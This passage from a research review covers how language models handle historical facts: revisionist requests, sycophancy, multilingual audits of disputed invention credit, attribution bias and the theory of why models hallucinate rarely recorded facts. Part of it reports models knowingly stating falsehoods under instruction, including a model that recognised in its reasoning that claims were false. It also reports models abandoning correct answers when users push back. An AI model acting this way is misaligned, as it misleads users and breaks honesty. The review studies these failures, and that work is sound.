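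The rise in the last column mostly reflects compliance rather than ignorance. GPT-4.1 mini gave a non-factual answer to 11.5% of the neutral prompts and 80.7% of the revisionist ones, which covered the same events in the same formats. So for at least 69% of the prompts (80.7 − 11.5), it must have given the factual account when the request was neutral and abandoned it when asked for a revisionist one. The same subtraction gives between 65% and 81% for the other four models. A debate speech for one side is a legitimate request, and a human speechwriter might also write what the client asked for. Ortu and colleagues call the result a systemic failure of robustness, which is fair for a post that denies an atrocity, but the result doesn't show that someone who asks one of these models a plain question will get the denial.

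No professional historians helped curate the data or judge the answers. Ortu and colleagues chose the events and wrote both accounts, mainly from English-language or Western academic sources, and they acknowledge that their own views affect every score. Seven countries supply 84% of the events, and Iran's rate of non-factual answers, the highest of any country, is based on a single event. The graders also differed, with one flagging 8% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers to neutral prompts and another flagging 28%. Their majority verdict matched that of five human raters 86% of the time, but this was checked on only 30 answers. Errors of this size would not erase the large gap between the two columns, though they might erase small differences between models.

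Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, gives clearer evidence that a model can repeat a falsehood without believing it. It reports results on MASK, a test that first asks for a model's view of a claim and then checks whether the model contradicts that view under pressure. Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate than Anthropic's other models since Mythos Preview. When the developer's standing instructions pushed it to, it wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. More historical knowledge would not have prevented these errors, because the model recognised in its written reasoning that the claims were false. It went along with them partly because it judged them to be "low-harm".

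### When a user insists

Users can also pressure a model after it answers correctly. For example, a model may date Bell's telephone patent to 1876, then apologise and agree when the user replies, "No, it was 1878". Researchers call a model's tendency to side with the user sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive".

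*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Some of those changes were improvements. But if a model judged 80% of true-or-false claims correctly and then reversed 46% of its answers at random, its accuracy would fall to about 52%, little better than guessing.

The size of the effect depends on what the user says. *FIGS* (2026) describes the four levels of objection in SycEval, a widely used test: the user contradicts the answer, then also claims expertise, then adds a justification, and finally adds an invented citation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* criticises such tests for using one fixed script, since the number of turns and whether the user names a rival answer may affect the result. It also cites a finding that models respond quite differently when the user phrases a view as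 a question instead of an assertion.

None of these studies measures how often models accept falsehoods in questions about history. SycEval's questions are on mathematics and medicine. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) comes closer because it uses yes-or-no questions from online searches, but these are not specifically historical. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its earlier models, but it measured excessive praise, agreement and apology, not whether the model abandons facts. On KaBLE, models often corrected a user's false belief when the user had only asked what that belief was, so current models do not agree with everything a user says.

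The study of Chinese models also separates two ways a model can yield to a user. It can adopt the user's wrong answer, or it can change a correct answer to "uncertain". The second is less harmful, but if a test counted only agreement with the user, a training method that merely replaced the first behaviour with the second would appear to solve the problem.

A model is not always wrong to give way to a user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that models do so partly because they were already unsure of their answers. If a model has partly guessed the birthday of the painter Mohammed Racim, it has good reason to reconsider when a user offers another date, but it has no such reason to move the well-known date of Bell's telephone patent to 1878.

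## Who gets the credit when an invention is disputed

The question of who invented the telephone has no single right answer, unlike the date of Bell's patent. The main evidence on how models handle such questions is an audit by Guey and colleagues, who asked eleven models about 21 disputes in June 2026. They recorded the claimants named in each answer and any mention of a dispute, but did not try to decide who deserved the credit.

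### The design of the audit

The audit included only inventions and discoveries with claimants from at least two countries and at least one peer-reviewed source on their rival claims. Radio, insulin, calculus and movable-type printing all qualified. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) served as a control. Its three main claimants worked in the United States and Britain, both English-speaking countries, so the language of the question should make little difference to which of them appear in the answer.

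For each dispute, Guey and colleagues asked an open question ("Who invented X?") and at least one question that named two claimants ("Was X invented by A or by B?"), with the names in both orders. They wrote the questions in twelve languages, which gave 1,380 prompts, and sent each prompt to every model five times, which produced 75,896 answers that they could code. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stronger models have come out since, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

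Those two small models also coded the answers, though neither supplied the final code for its own.

| Code | What the answer does | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Presents one claimant as the settled inventor and names no rival | 4.6% |
| Partial acknowledgment | Names a main claimant and at least one rival, or mentions that credit sometimes goes elsewhere | 34.9% |
| Contested | Presents the credit as genuinely open | 60.5% |

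A hedged answer such as "Bell probably invented the telephone" still counts as erasure, because it names no rival. An answer that gives reasons why there was no single inventor counts as contested.

The two graders agreed on 98.4% of decisions about whether an answer named a particular claimant, so the results on naming are fairly reliable. The results on erasure are less reliable, even though the graders agreed on 97% of answers, because erasure is so rare that they would have agreed on most answers even if they had assigned that label at random at the same rate. The published figures imply that when at least one grader saw erasure in an answer, both did less than half the time. The 4.6% is therefore a rough estimate. No humans checked a sample of the graders' labels.

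### How often rivals disappear

The overall rate also understates how often answers to open questions erase all rivals, because only about 18% of the prompts were open. On these, 11.2% of answers erased all rivals, compared with 3.1% when the question named two claimants. Part of that drop is nearly automatic, because an answer such as "Bell, not Meucci" names a rival and so doesn't count as erasure under the coding rules. Still, users who name a rival in their question will usually get an answer that mentions that person, since answers included a claimant offered in the question 84% to 91% of the time.

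The share of answers that left out all rival claimants varied much more between disputes than between question forms. It was 23.6% for insulin, 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket and 10.0% for the airplane, but 0.8% for radio and zero for calculus. Guey and colleagues point out that the highest rates occur where a dominant English-language claimant faces less prominent rivals. For insulin, the dominant claimant is Frederick Banting, a Canadian, and the rival is Nicolae Paulescu, a Romanian physiologist.

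The pattern has exceptions. Bell is just as dominant, yet the rate for the telephone was only 1.7%. The periodic table had a rate of 9.0%, and its dominant claimant, Dmitri Mendeleev, was Russian. How much people have written about the dispute itself may matter more, since the quarrels over the telephone and calculus are famous, but the audit did not measure this.

The rate at which models erased rival claimants also varied, from 0.7% for GLM-5.1 to 11.5% for Grok 4.3. Guey and colleagues attribute some of the spread to short answers, which have less room for rivals. But length can't explain all of it. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.3 wrote similarly brief answers, averaging 174 and 207 tokens, but erased rivals in 8.7% and 3.2% of them, respectively. Grok 4.3 had the highest rate even though its answers were about three times as long as either model's.

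### Asking in a claimant's own language

The audit mainly tested whether models name a claimant more often when asked in the language of the country that champions the claim. Meucci's language is counted as Italian because Italy champions his claim, although he worked in New York. The table shows how often models named eight of the claimants.

| Claimant | Dispute | Language | Named in that language | Named in other languages | Difference in points |
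|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% | +14 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Peter Mansfield | MRI (control) | English | 98% | 94% | +4 |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
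| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% | −1 |

Models named Bell, Newton and the Wright brothers in practically every answer in every language, so these men could hardly be named more often in any one language. Someone who asks only in English will therefore hear about the famous claimants but is less likely to hear about Popov or Santos-Dumont.

In the MRI control, models named two of the claimants 4 points more often in English and the third 2 points more often. Guey and colleagues reasonably call this little or no effect, but it gives an idea of how large a difference has to be before it means much. In the full results, 33 of the 55 entries changed by 4 points or less. Popov's 37-point difference is far outside that range, while Meucci's 6-point difference is only just outside it.

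Across all claimants, the odds that models named a claimant were 1.80 times as high when the question was in the language associated with that claimant (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.33 to 2.43). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If models name a claimant in half of their answers, the odds are 1. They would rise to 1.8, which is a probability of 1.8/2.8, or 64%. For a claimant named in 90% of answers, the odds would rise from 9 to 16.2, which is a probability of about 94%.

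The odds ratio of 1.80 corresponds to an average gain of 6.3 percentage points in how often models name the claimant, not to an 80% higher chance of naming them. For a claimant who starts at 50%, the confidence interval allows a rise to between 57% and 71%. The odds ratio is adjusted for answer length, question form and the claimants' prominence, and it stayed between 1.48 and 1.93 when any one dispute was left out. On open questions alone it was 3.01, enough to raise a claimant from 50% to 75%. The effect is probably smaller overall because most of the questions already contained two names.

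A model can also name a claimant without endorsing the claim. For example, an answer can mention that Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895 and still conclude that Guglielmo Marconi built the first practical radio system. The audit therefore shows that models are much more likely to mention Popov to Russian speakers, but it does not show that they credit him with inventing the radio.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's language, because models replied in the user's language 99.2% of the time. A model might give Popov more prominence because the question is in Russian or because it is answering in Russian. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) provides slight evidence that the question's language matters by itself. Llama 3 models answered Chinese and Korean questions mostly in English, yet did better on them than on English translations.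 However, those questions had single right answers, unlike disputes over inventions, and the models are old.

Models seem to recognize the less prominent claimants in every language but to mention them unprompted more often in some languages than in others. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) asked 36 models about particular people and tools by name. For a subset of 240, switching from English to Chinese changed no group's recognition rate by more than 4 points. Most of these people were researchers and other modern figures, so the comparison with nineteenth-century inventors is loose, but the result fits the smaller language effect that Guey and colleagues found when their questions supplied names.

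On other subjects, the effect of language varies widely. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models on 14 political topics and found that answers varied about three times as much between languages as between models, although prompt wording mattered more than either. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences when it translated questions about rival countries from English into Russian, French and Chinese.

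### National memory or word counts

Guey and colleagues interpret their results as a form of national memory. In their view, countries commemorate inventors with holidays, stamps, museums and schoolbooks, as Russia does for Popov on its annual Radio Day, and a model trained on a country's texts repeats that country's preferred account. They compare this to "banal nationalism", the sociologist Michael Billig's term for routine, barely noticed reminders of nationhood. They accept that the mechanism may simply be how often a name and an invention appear together in each language's training text.

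To test the first reading, the researchers counted up to eight kinds of official commemoration for each claimant. The language effect grew only slightly with the count, and individual cases do not fit the pattern well. Jost Bürgi, a Swiss claimant to logarithms, and Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to movable type, had none of the eight kinds but still gained 9 and 11 points. Carl Scheele, a Swedish claimant to the discovery of oxygen, had five and gained nothing in Swedish. His result is awkward for the theory because he was one of four claimants the researchers had chosen as the cleanest test. All four were well commemorated at home but overshadowed elsewhere.

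Research on ordinary facts supports the plainer reading. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 1,197 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each one, they counted the documents in the training text of OLMo-7B, an open model, that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The probability of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93. The link was looser for single facts, where a simple cut-off on the count predicted with 60% to 84% accuracy, depending on the language, whether the model would be right. The model also got some rare facts right in languages other than English, mainly because it had learned them in English.

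Guey and colleagues also tested whether models favor claimants with longer Wikipedia articles in the language of the question. When they added article length to their analysis, the odds ratio for language fell only from 1.59 to 1.50, and article length had no clear effect of its own. This counts against the idea that models name Popov in Russian just because Russian Wikipedia has a longer article on him. It is a weak test of co-occurrence, though, because article length doesn't reflect how many other pages, such as school web pages, may each mention Popov once in connection with radio. A proper test would count such pages in the training text, which commercial developers do not publish.

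The two explanations are compatible, because Radio Day leads to Russian articles that mention Popov and radio together. But co-occurrence can account for the cases of Bürgi and Scheele without extra assumptions, so it is the better working explanation until someone shows that commemoration has an effect beyond the text it produces.

### Who gets credit for a quotation

Credit can also vary with an author's race and gender. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* using quotations, which usually have one documented author and don't raise the question of what "invented" means. Models recognise famous authors more often, so the researchers matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. One set had 7,964 quotations, split equally between Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Another had 7,656, split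 equally between Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

Eleven models received a direct prompt, which asked who wrote a quotation, and an indirect prompt, which didn't mention authorship and asked for a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written. Answers to the direct prompt were mostly wrong or missing. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations in the first set, and several models scored below 10%. Every model was most accurate on White men. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about ten percentage points more accurate on them than on any other group. Nine of the eleven models were at least twice as accurate on White authors as on Asian or Latino ones.

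Berman and colleagues measured how often answers to the indirect prompt left the author out. They then repeated the test after adding five quotations with their authors to the prompt, including the right pair. The table gives the share of answers that named no author in the first test and the share that did not name the right author in the second.

| Model and prompt | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
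|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, quotation only | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1, author supplied | 3.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, quotation only | 29.1% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, author supplied | 15.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.6% |

The prompt did not ask for an author, so omitting one is not an error. A model cannot say who wrote a quotation it does not recognise, which probably explains most of GPT-5.1's gap, since that gap practically vanished once the prompt supplied the author. Llama 4 Maverick still omitted Black women ten points more often than White men when the prompt named them, so failure to recognise quotations cannot fully explain that model's gap.

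The cause of the accuracy gap is harder to establish. For 3,188 of the quotations, Berman and colleagues counted web pages that contained both the author's name and the exact words. The averages were similar for all four groups, so how often the name and quotation appear together does not seem to explain the gap. But Google's counts are noisy and include other people with the same name, and the matching did not account for period or type of writing. A novelist taught in schools for a century could have the same number of results as a living columnist. The gap appears in so many models that it is hard to doubt, but such differences between the groups might explain some of it.

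### Women inventors and scientists

The "Matilda effect" is the tendency to overlook or suppress women's scientific achievements. *Female participation in science in the past 125 years* (2026) traces it through publication records since 1900. There seems to be no good test of whether language models repeat it when they credit inventions and discoveries. The audit of 21 disputes cannot test for it, because all the claimants in its results are men. For the discovery of HIV, the audit lists Luc Montagnier and Robert Gallo. It omits Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize with Montagnier for that discovery, so an answer that described the two men's dispute and left her out could still count as fully contested.

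The nearest evidence is about which scientists models recognise. Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, asked three models from 2024 for profiles of 100,000 physicists and checked the replies against a scholarly database. After adjustment for citations, publications and career stage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 2.3% of the men and 1.5% of the women. Among scientists with at least 10,000 citations, it recognised 71% of the men and 57% of the women. The models were more likely to recognise scientists with Wikipedia pages, but men and women were about equally likely to have a page after the same adjustment, so having a page cannot explain the gap.

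Newer models still show a gender difference. Li and Shi found in July 2026 that recognition of computer science faculty was 8.5 points higher for those with typically male names than for those with typically female ones.

These recognition tests are a poor measure of credit, however, because they give the model a scientist's name and ask what that person did. A test of credit would ask who discovered nuclear fission and check whether the answer mentioned Lise Meitner as well as Otto Hahn. Li and Shi found that the two kinds of question can give very different results. For well-known software with a little-known creator, models reliably mentioned the software when asked about the creator, but often did not mention the creator when asked about the software. A model could therefore describe Meitner's work accurately and still omit her from an answer about fission.

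Studies of related tasks disagree on whether models favour men. Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, found that models asked for an Olympic result without a stated gender often gave only the men's result. According to Berman and colleagues, *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that models choosing references from a list preferred those with male authors' names. But *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that the authors models recommended had a gender split almost identical to the real one.

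### Marking a disputed answer

A benchmark with one reference answer, such as SimpleQA Verified, gives no credit for describing a dispute. The audit's codes do give credit for this, but they record whether an answer names rivals, not whether its claims about them are true. The table applies the written rules of both schemes to five possible replies to "Who invented the telephone?"

| Reply | Reference answer "Bell" | Audit's code | Historical quality |
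|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | Correct | Erasure | Right about the patent, but omits the rivals |
| Bell, although Meucci and Gray have rival claims | Correct | Partial | Names the rivals but gives no reasons |
| Several people contributed, so there was no single inventor | Not attempted | Contested | Defensible but uninformative |
| Meucci patented it in 1871 and Bell stole it | Incorrect | Partial | False, since Meucci only filed a caveat |
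| Bell patented it in 1876, after Reis had sent musical tones and Meucci had filed a caveat | Correct | Partial | Accurate about all three |

The audit's code puts the false story about Meucci in the same category as the most accurate reply and ranks the vague third reply above both. That is acceptable in a study of which names come up but would be a bad way to score reliability.

A better scheme would give graders a list of the main claimants, what each did and the evidence for it. An answer would earn points for each claimant it described correctly and lose points for each false statement. It could name Bell or decline to choose, as long as it explained what it meant by "invented" and did not present weak evidence as equal to strong evidence. An answer that said only "Bell" would earn some of the points. "I don't know" would count as an abstention, but a reasoned answer that several people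 share the credit would not.

The audit's graders agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who was named but on only 79.1% of the three-level codes, mostly because they drew the line between "partial" and "contested" differently. Several narrow questions about an answer's contents should therefore give more consistent marks than one overall judgement. The test would also need to ask in several languages and report the scores separately, since an average could hide that a model mentions Popov only when asked in Russian.

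If a benchmark needs a single answer, its designers can ask a narrower question, such as who received US patent 174,465. But this removes the dispute from the test, and a model that answers correctly may still leave out Meucci when someone asks who invented the telephone. Before a benchmark could ask the broader question, historians would have to agree on the list of claimants, because graders whose list for the discovery of HIV omits Barré-Sinoussi would not penalise an answer that omits her.

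## Why theory expects errors on rarely recorded facts

Thousands of documents discuss who invented the telephone, but most patent holders left little or no trace in print. The biographies checked against Wikipedia showed that models do much worse on such people. Bad sources cause some errors, but there is a mathematical argument that a model would make others even if its training text contained no mistakes.

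Kalai and Vempala proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) for a simplified world in which each document contains at most one fact and the model writes without a prompt. In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai and three colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They also argued that the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. The same four researchers made their case in *Nature* in 2026, in an article that Georgia Tech announced as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

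### From judging to generating

Kalai and colleagues start from a true-or-false test that they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text. The other half are plausible errors, picked at random. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a statement "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The model's mistakes on this test set a lower limit on how often it generates errors:

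- error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose the model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the rule labels them all "error". That label is incorrect only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, also 99.7%.

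The factor of two comes from the test's even mix of valid statements and errors. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the threshold, it generates that statement more than twice as often as the statement appears in the test, where its share is only 1/(2|E|). Now suppose the model wrongly gives low probabilities to true statements that make up 10% of real text. If the model is calibrated, low-probability statements also make up about 10% of its output. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each of the low-probability ones has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of that 10% must therefore be errors, while the mislabelled true statements make up only 5% of the test.

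The term |V|/|E| accounts for true statements that the model produces by luck. It is tiny for birthdays, which have hundreds of wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer for each right one, which makes the term so large that the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem for that case.

The term δ compares the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the threshold with the share of real text that does. Pretraining tends to make these shares equal. If the model gave these statements too little probability, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor would improve its predictions, so training would tend to raise them. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after further training. This supports the account only indirectly, because choosing among four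 options differs from writing statements.

A model can be calibrated in this sense without any information about which plausible statements are true. If it gave them all the same probability, its δ would be zero.

The argument also does not depend on models writing one word at a time, which Azaria and Mitchell blamed for the false claim about Tiztoutine. Kalai and Vempala point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents is equivalent to a set of next-word probabilities, so an ideal model of either kind would err equally often. They accept that real models, which have limited computation, may also err by starting a sentence they cannot finish accurately.

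### Counting what the training text left out

The bound applies most clearly to what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict. A calibrated model's error rate on such facts therefore depends on how many of them are missing from its training text.

Researchers can't count missing facts directly, but they can estimate their share from the facts that appear only once. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. For a collection of birthday statements, the missing mass is the probability that the next statement will concern a person whose birthday is not yet in the collection. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once divided by the total number of birthday statements, repeats included. Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the singleton rate.

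To see why the estimate works, suppose one person accounts for a share *q* of all birthday statements, and the training text contains *N* statements drawn independently.

- The chance that this person never appears is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so the person adds *q*(1 − *q*)ᴺ to the expected missing mass.
- The chance that this person appears exactly once is *Nq*(1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻¹. Divided by *N*, this is *q*(1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻¹, the person's expected contribution to the singleton rate.

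The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − *q*, which is almost exactly 1 for anyone who isn't extremely famous. Adding up each one over everybody therefore gives an expected singleton rate almost equal to the expected missing mass.

Now suppose the training text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, 200 of them once and the other 800 six times on average.

| Birthday appears | People | Statements |
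|---|---|---|
| Once | 200 | 200 |
| More than once | 800 | 4,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The singleton rate is the 200 people who appear once divided by the 5,000 statements, or 4%. If a calibrated model wrote 1,000 birthday statements, about 40 would concern people whose birthdays it had never seen, and practically all 40 would be wrong. A fifth of the people appear once, but the rate is lower than 20% because it is a share of statements, not people. If the other 800 people appeared only twice each, it would be 200/1,800, or 11%. Kalai and colleagues illustrate their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. By their definition, this holds only if the first 20% is a share of statements.

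The 200 people whose birthdays appear only once in the training data are used to estimate how often people outside the table come up. The model need not get those 200 wrong. A model with a perfect memory would give all 1,000 birthdays correctly and err only on people outside the table. Real models forget some facts that appeared only once, which adds errors that the bound does not count.

A language model should get Einstein's birthday right because so many documents give it. If chance alone determined which documents entered the training text, a birthday with ten expected mentions would be missing from that text about once in 22,000 cases. A minor inventor's birthday with one expected mention, perhaps in an obituary, would be missing 37% of the time, and a model would then have to guess or abstain.

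The formal version of the result holds with at least 99% probability:

- error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The 2 counts the two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and this term is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The next term allows for chance in which statements entered the training text. It is 122 points for a collection of 5,000 statements, 12 points for a million and 1.5 points for 100 million. The formula therefore guarantees nothing about a collection of only 5,000 statements, and the table only illustrates the reasoning.

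Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit. Their example is a model that memorises every birthday in the training text and picks random dates for everyone else. It abstains exactly as often as abstentions appear in the training text, which would be rare in practice because people seldom write that they don't know when someone was born.

### Why right-or-wrong marking favours guesses

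A developer could use post-training to make a model abstain far more often than its training text does, but the way tests are usually scored gives no reason to. If only right answers earn a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, which is never less than the 0 for abstaining. This remains true when a model can search the web, because when the search fails, a wrong guess still scores the same 0 as abstaining.

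Two models might each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 400. The second guesses and is right one time in ten, so it gives 640 correct answers and 360 false ones. A developer who keeps the version with more correct answers will keep the second. If that happens at every round of development, guessing becomes more common even if nobody intends it.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

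Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which simplifies to (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the preprint gives 2, evidently a slip) and 9 points at 90%. If the threshold were not stated, the question would not specify how cautious to be, and a model's ranking would depend on a penalty that the test designers had chosen privately. Experiments are needed to establish whether models follow such an instruction.

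The proof is valid, but it concerns scores, not what developers do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which declined most of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, even though accuracy tests were common. The incentive to score well on such tests probably encourages guessing in general, but it cannot explain why models from the same period differed so much.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, drawn with repeats. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it matched no real film, for example because it named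 the wrong director for *Dune: Part Two*.

The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when no record was a singleton to about 50% when all of them were. The theory's lower bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose as well. At a singleton rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of about 50% fits the bound only if miscalibration was at least about 50 points. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not test it strictly, because the exact relationship varied a good deal between models and data.

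They then trained four small, older language models on 10,000 made-up biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations. They also tested the theory's less obvious prediction that a badly calibrated model can hallucinate less. Late in the training of Google's T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. This made the model overconfident about those people, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Miao and Kearns suggest that the model then wrote more often about people whose details it had learned well and less often about those it had learned less reliably.

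The effect held only partly in two versions of GPT-2, where early repetition reduced hallucination by 8 to 10% but late repetition increased it. Miscalibration therefore makes it possible for a model to make fewer errors, but does not guarantee it. The experiments support the direction the theory predicts, but not its exact figures for current models, which are far larger and learn from ordinary text. The experiments are also not fully independent of the theory, since the published version lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match Kalai's and Vempala's.

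Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, found that singletons can also be useful. They trained models from two open families on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, varying the singleton rate. Models trained on more singletons more often produced correct answers that scientists had found only after the models' knowledge cutoff. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated. This fits the idea that singletons lead a model to generate statements it has never seen, but it also shows that such statements can be true.

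### Objections and limits

That result bears on the most questionable assumption in Kalai and Vempala's theory, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that this assumption would make it practically impossible for any program to discover anything. They instead assume a band of promising candidates, each with a moderate chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model should produce one discovery for every false statement within the band.

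Many historical claims follow this kind of pattern. A model that has read nothing about where a nineteenth-century engineer named Müller was born can guess Germany and often be right. If such guesses succeeded 60% of the time, the 4% error rate in the birthday example would fall to 1.6%. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect errors on exact dates, patent numbers and middle names than on nationality or profession.

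Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that one of the correction terms in the 2023 result grows with the size of the training text, unless one assumes that all unseen statements are also equally probable on average. Without that assumption, the bound guarantees nothing for a large enough collection, which is a problem for a theory about models that train on much of the web. The 2025 version avoids this problem with a different assumption. It allows some people to come up far more often than others, but assumes that each person's correct answer is a random choice from the possible ones, which is reasonable for birthdays but doubtful for birthplaces.

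Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated models, though some writers conclude from such proofs that it is inevitable in general. They point out that someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates, using a database of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. The bound allows for this through δ. A model that always says "I don't know" puts nearly all its probability on a reply that is rare in real text, so its δ is close to 1 and the lower limit disappears. The theory therefore applies directly to pretrained models but not to the chatbots people use, because post-training has changed how often those chatbots abstain.

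The bound also does not explain every famous error. Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and library indexes, so the bound does not require models to invent references. By the same reasoning, it probably did not require the wrong titles that three chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation. A model may instead have too little capacity to store every title, or may have learned to guess. Its actual error rate on a type of fact can therefore be far above the theoretical minimum, even when the singleton rate is low.

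The calculation does not cover errors copied from sources, because both proofs assume error-free training text. If a hundred books credit the wrong person with an invention, a well-calibrated model will repeat the mistake, and the false credit will not be a singleton. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues expect error rates on real text to be higher than their minimum, but they give no formula for the difference. They also classify every reply as either valid or an error, which does not suit answers about disputed credit, such as "Bell" for the telephone.

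### Avoiding errors by covering less

Another branch of theory concerns what a program could achieve if it did not have to imitate the frequencies in its training text. In a model that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an opponent secretly chooses one set of strings from a known collection of sets and reveals its members one at a time. The program must keep naming unrevealed members of the chosen set. Suppose the sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the opponent has revealed 6 and 12. The program can safely name 18, because every set that contains 6 and 12 also contains 18.

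Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable collection of sets (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some program eventually stops making errors. But that program may name only a small part of the target set. If the secret set in the example is the even numbers, a program that names only multiples of 6 is always right but misses two thirds of the even numbers. Researchers use "breadth" to mean the share of the set that a program covers. Later work showed that a program can always reach a breadth of one half for countable collections, and that no higher breadth can be guaranteed.

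Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, asked what changes if the program may keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they constructed a collection, too large to number in a list, that a program can handle at that rate but at no lower one. For every breadth up to one half, they also found collections on which allowing more errors, however many, would not increase breadth. In one extreme case, an opponent can prevent any given program from ever naming a correct string.

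The results are about infinite sets and unlimited time, so they give no error rate for questions about inventors. They show that allowing errors does not always increase coverage, even though a cautious program can often avoid errors by covering less. They also show that a low error rate can be misleading, because a program can achieve it by repeating a few correct strings while most of the different strings it produces are wrong. Similarly, a chatbot asked a million questions about Einstein and a thousand about obscure engineers could have a very low overall error rate while getting nearly every engineer's birthday wrong.

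## What training experiments show about recalling people

The singleton argument explains why a model errs about people its training text omits, but not how often, or in what form, a fact must appear before a model can recall it. This is hard to study with real people. A model that gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question and its answer. Most developers do not publish their training text, so researchers usually cannot check which. Researchers therefore invent people, generate their biographies by program and train a model on these alone, so that they know exactly which facts about each person the training text contains, how often and in what words.

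### One biography or five

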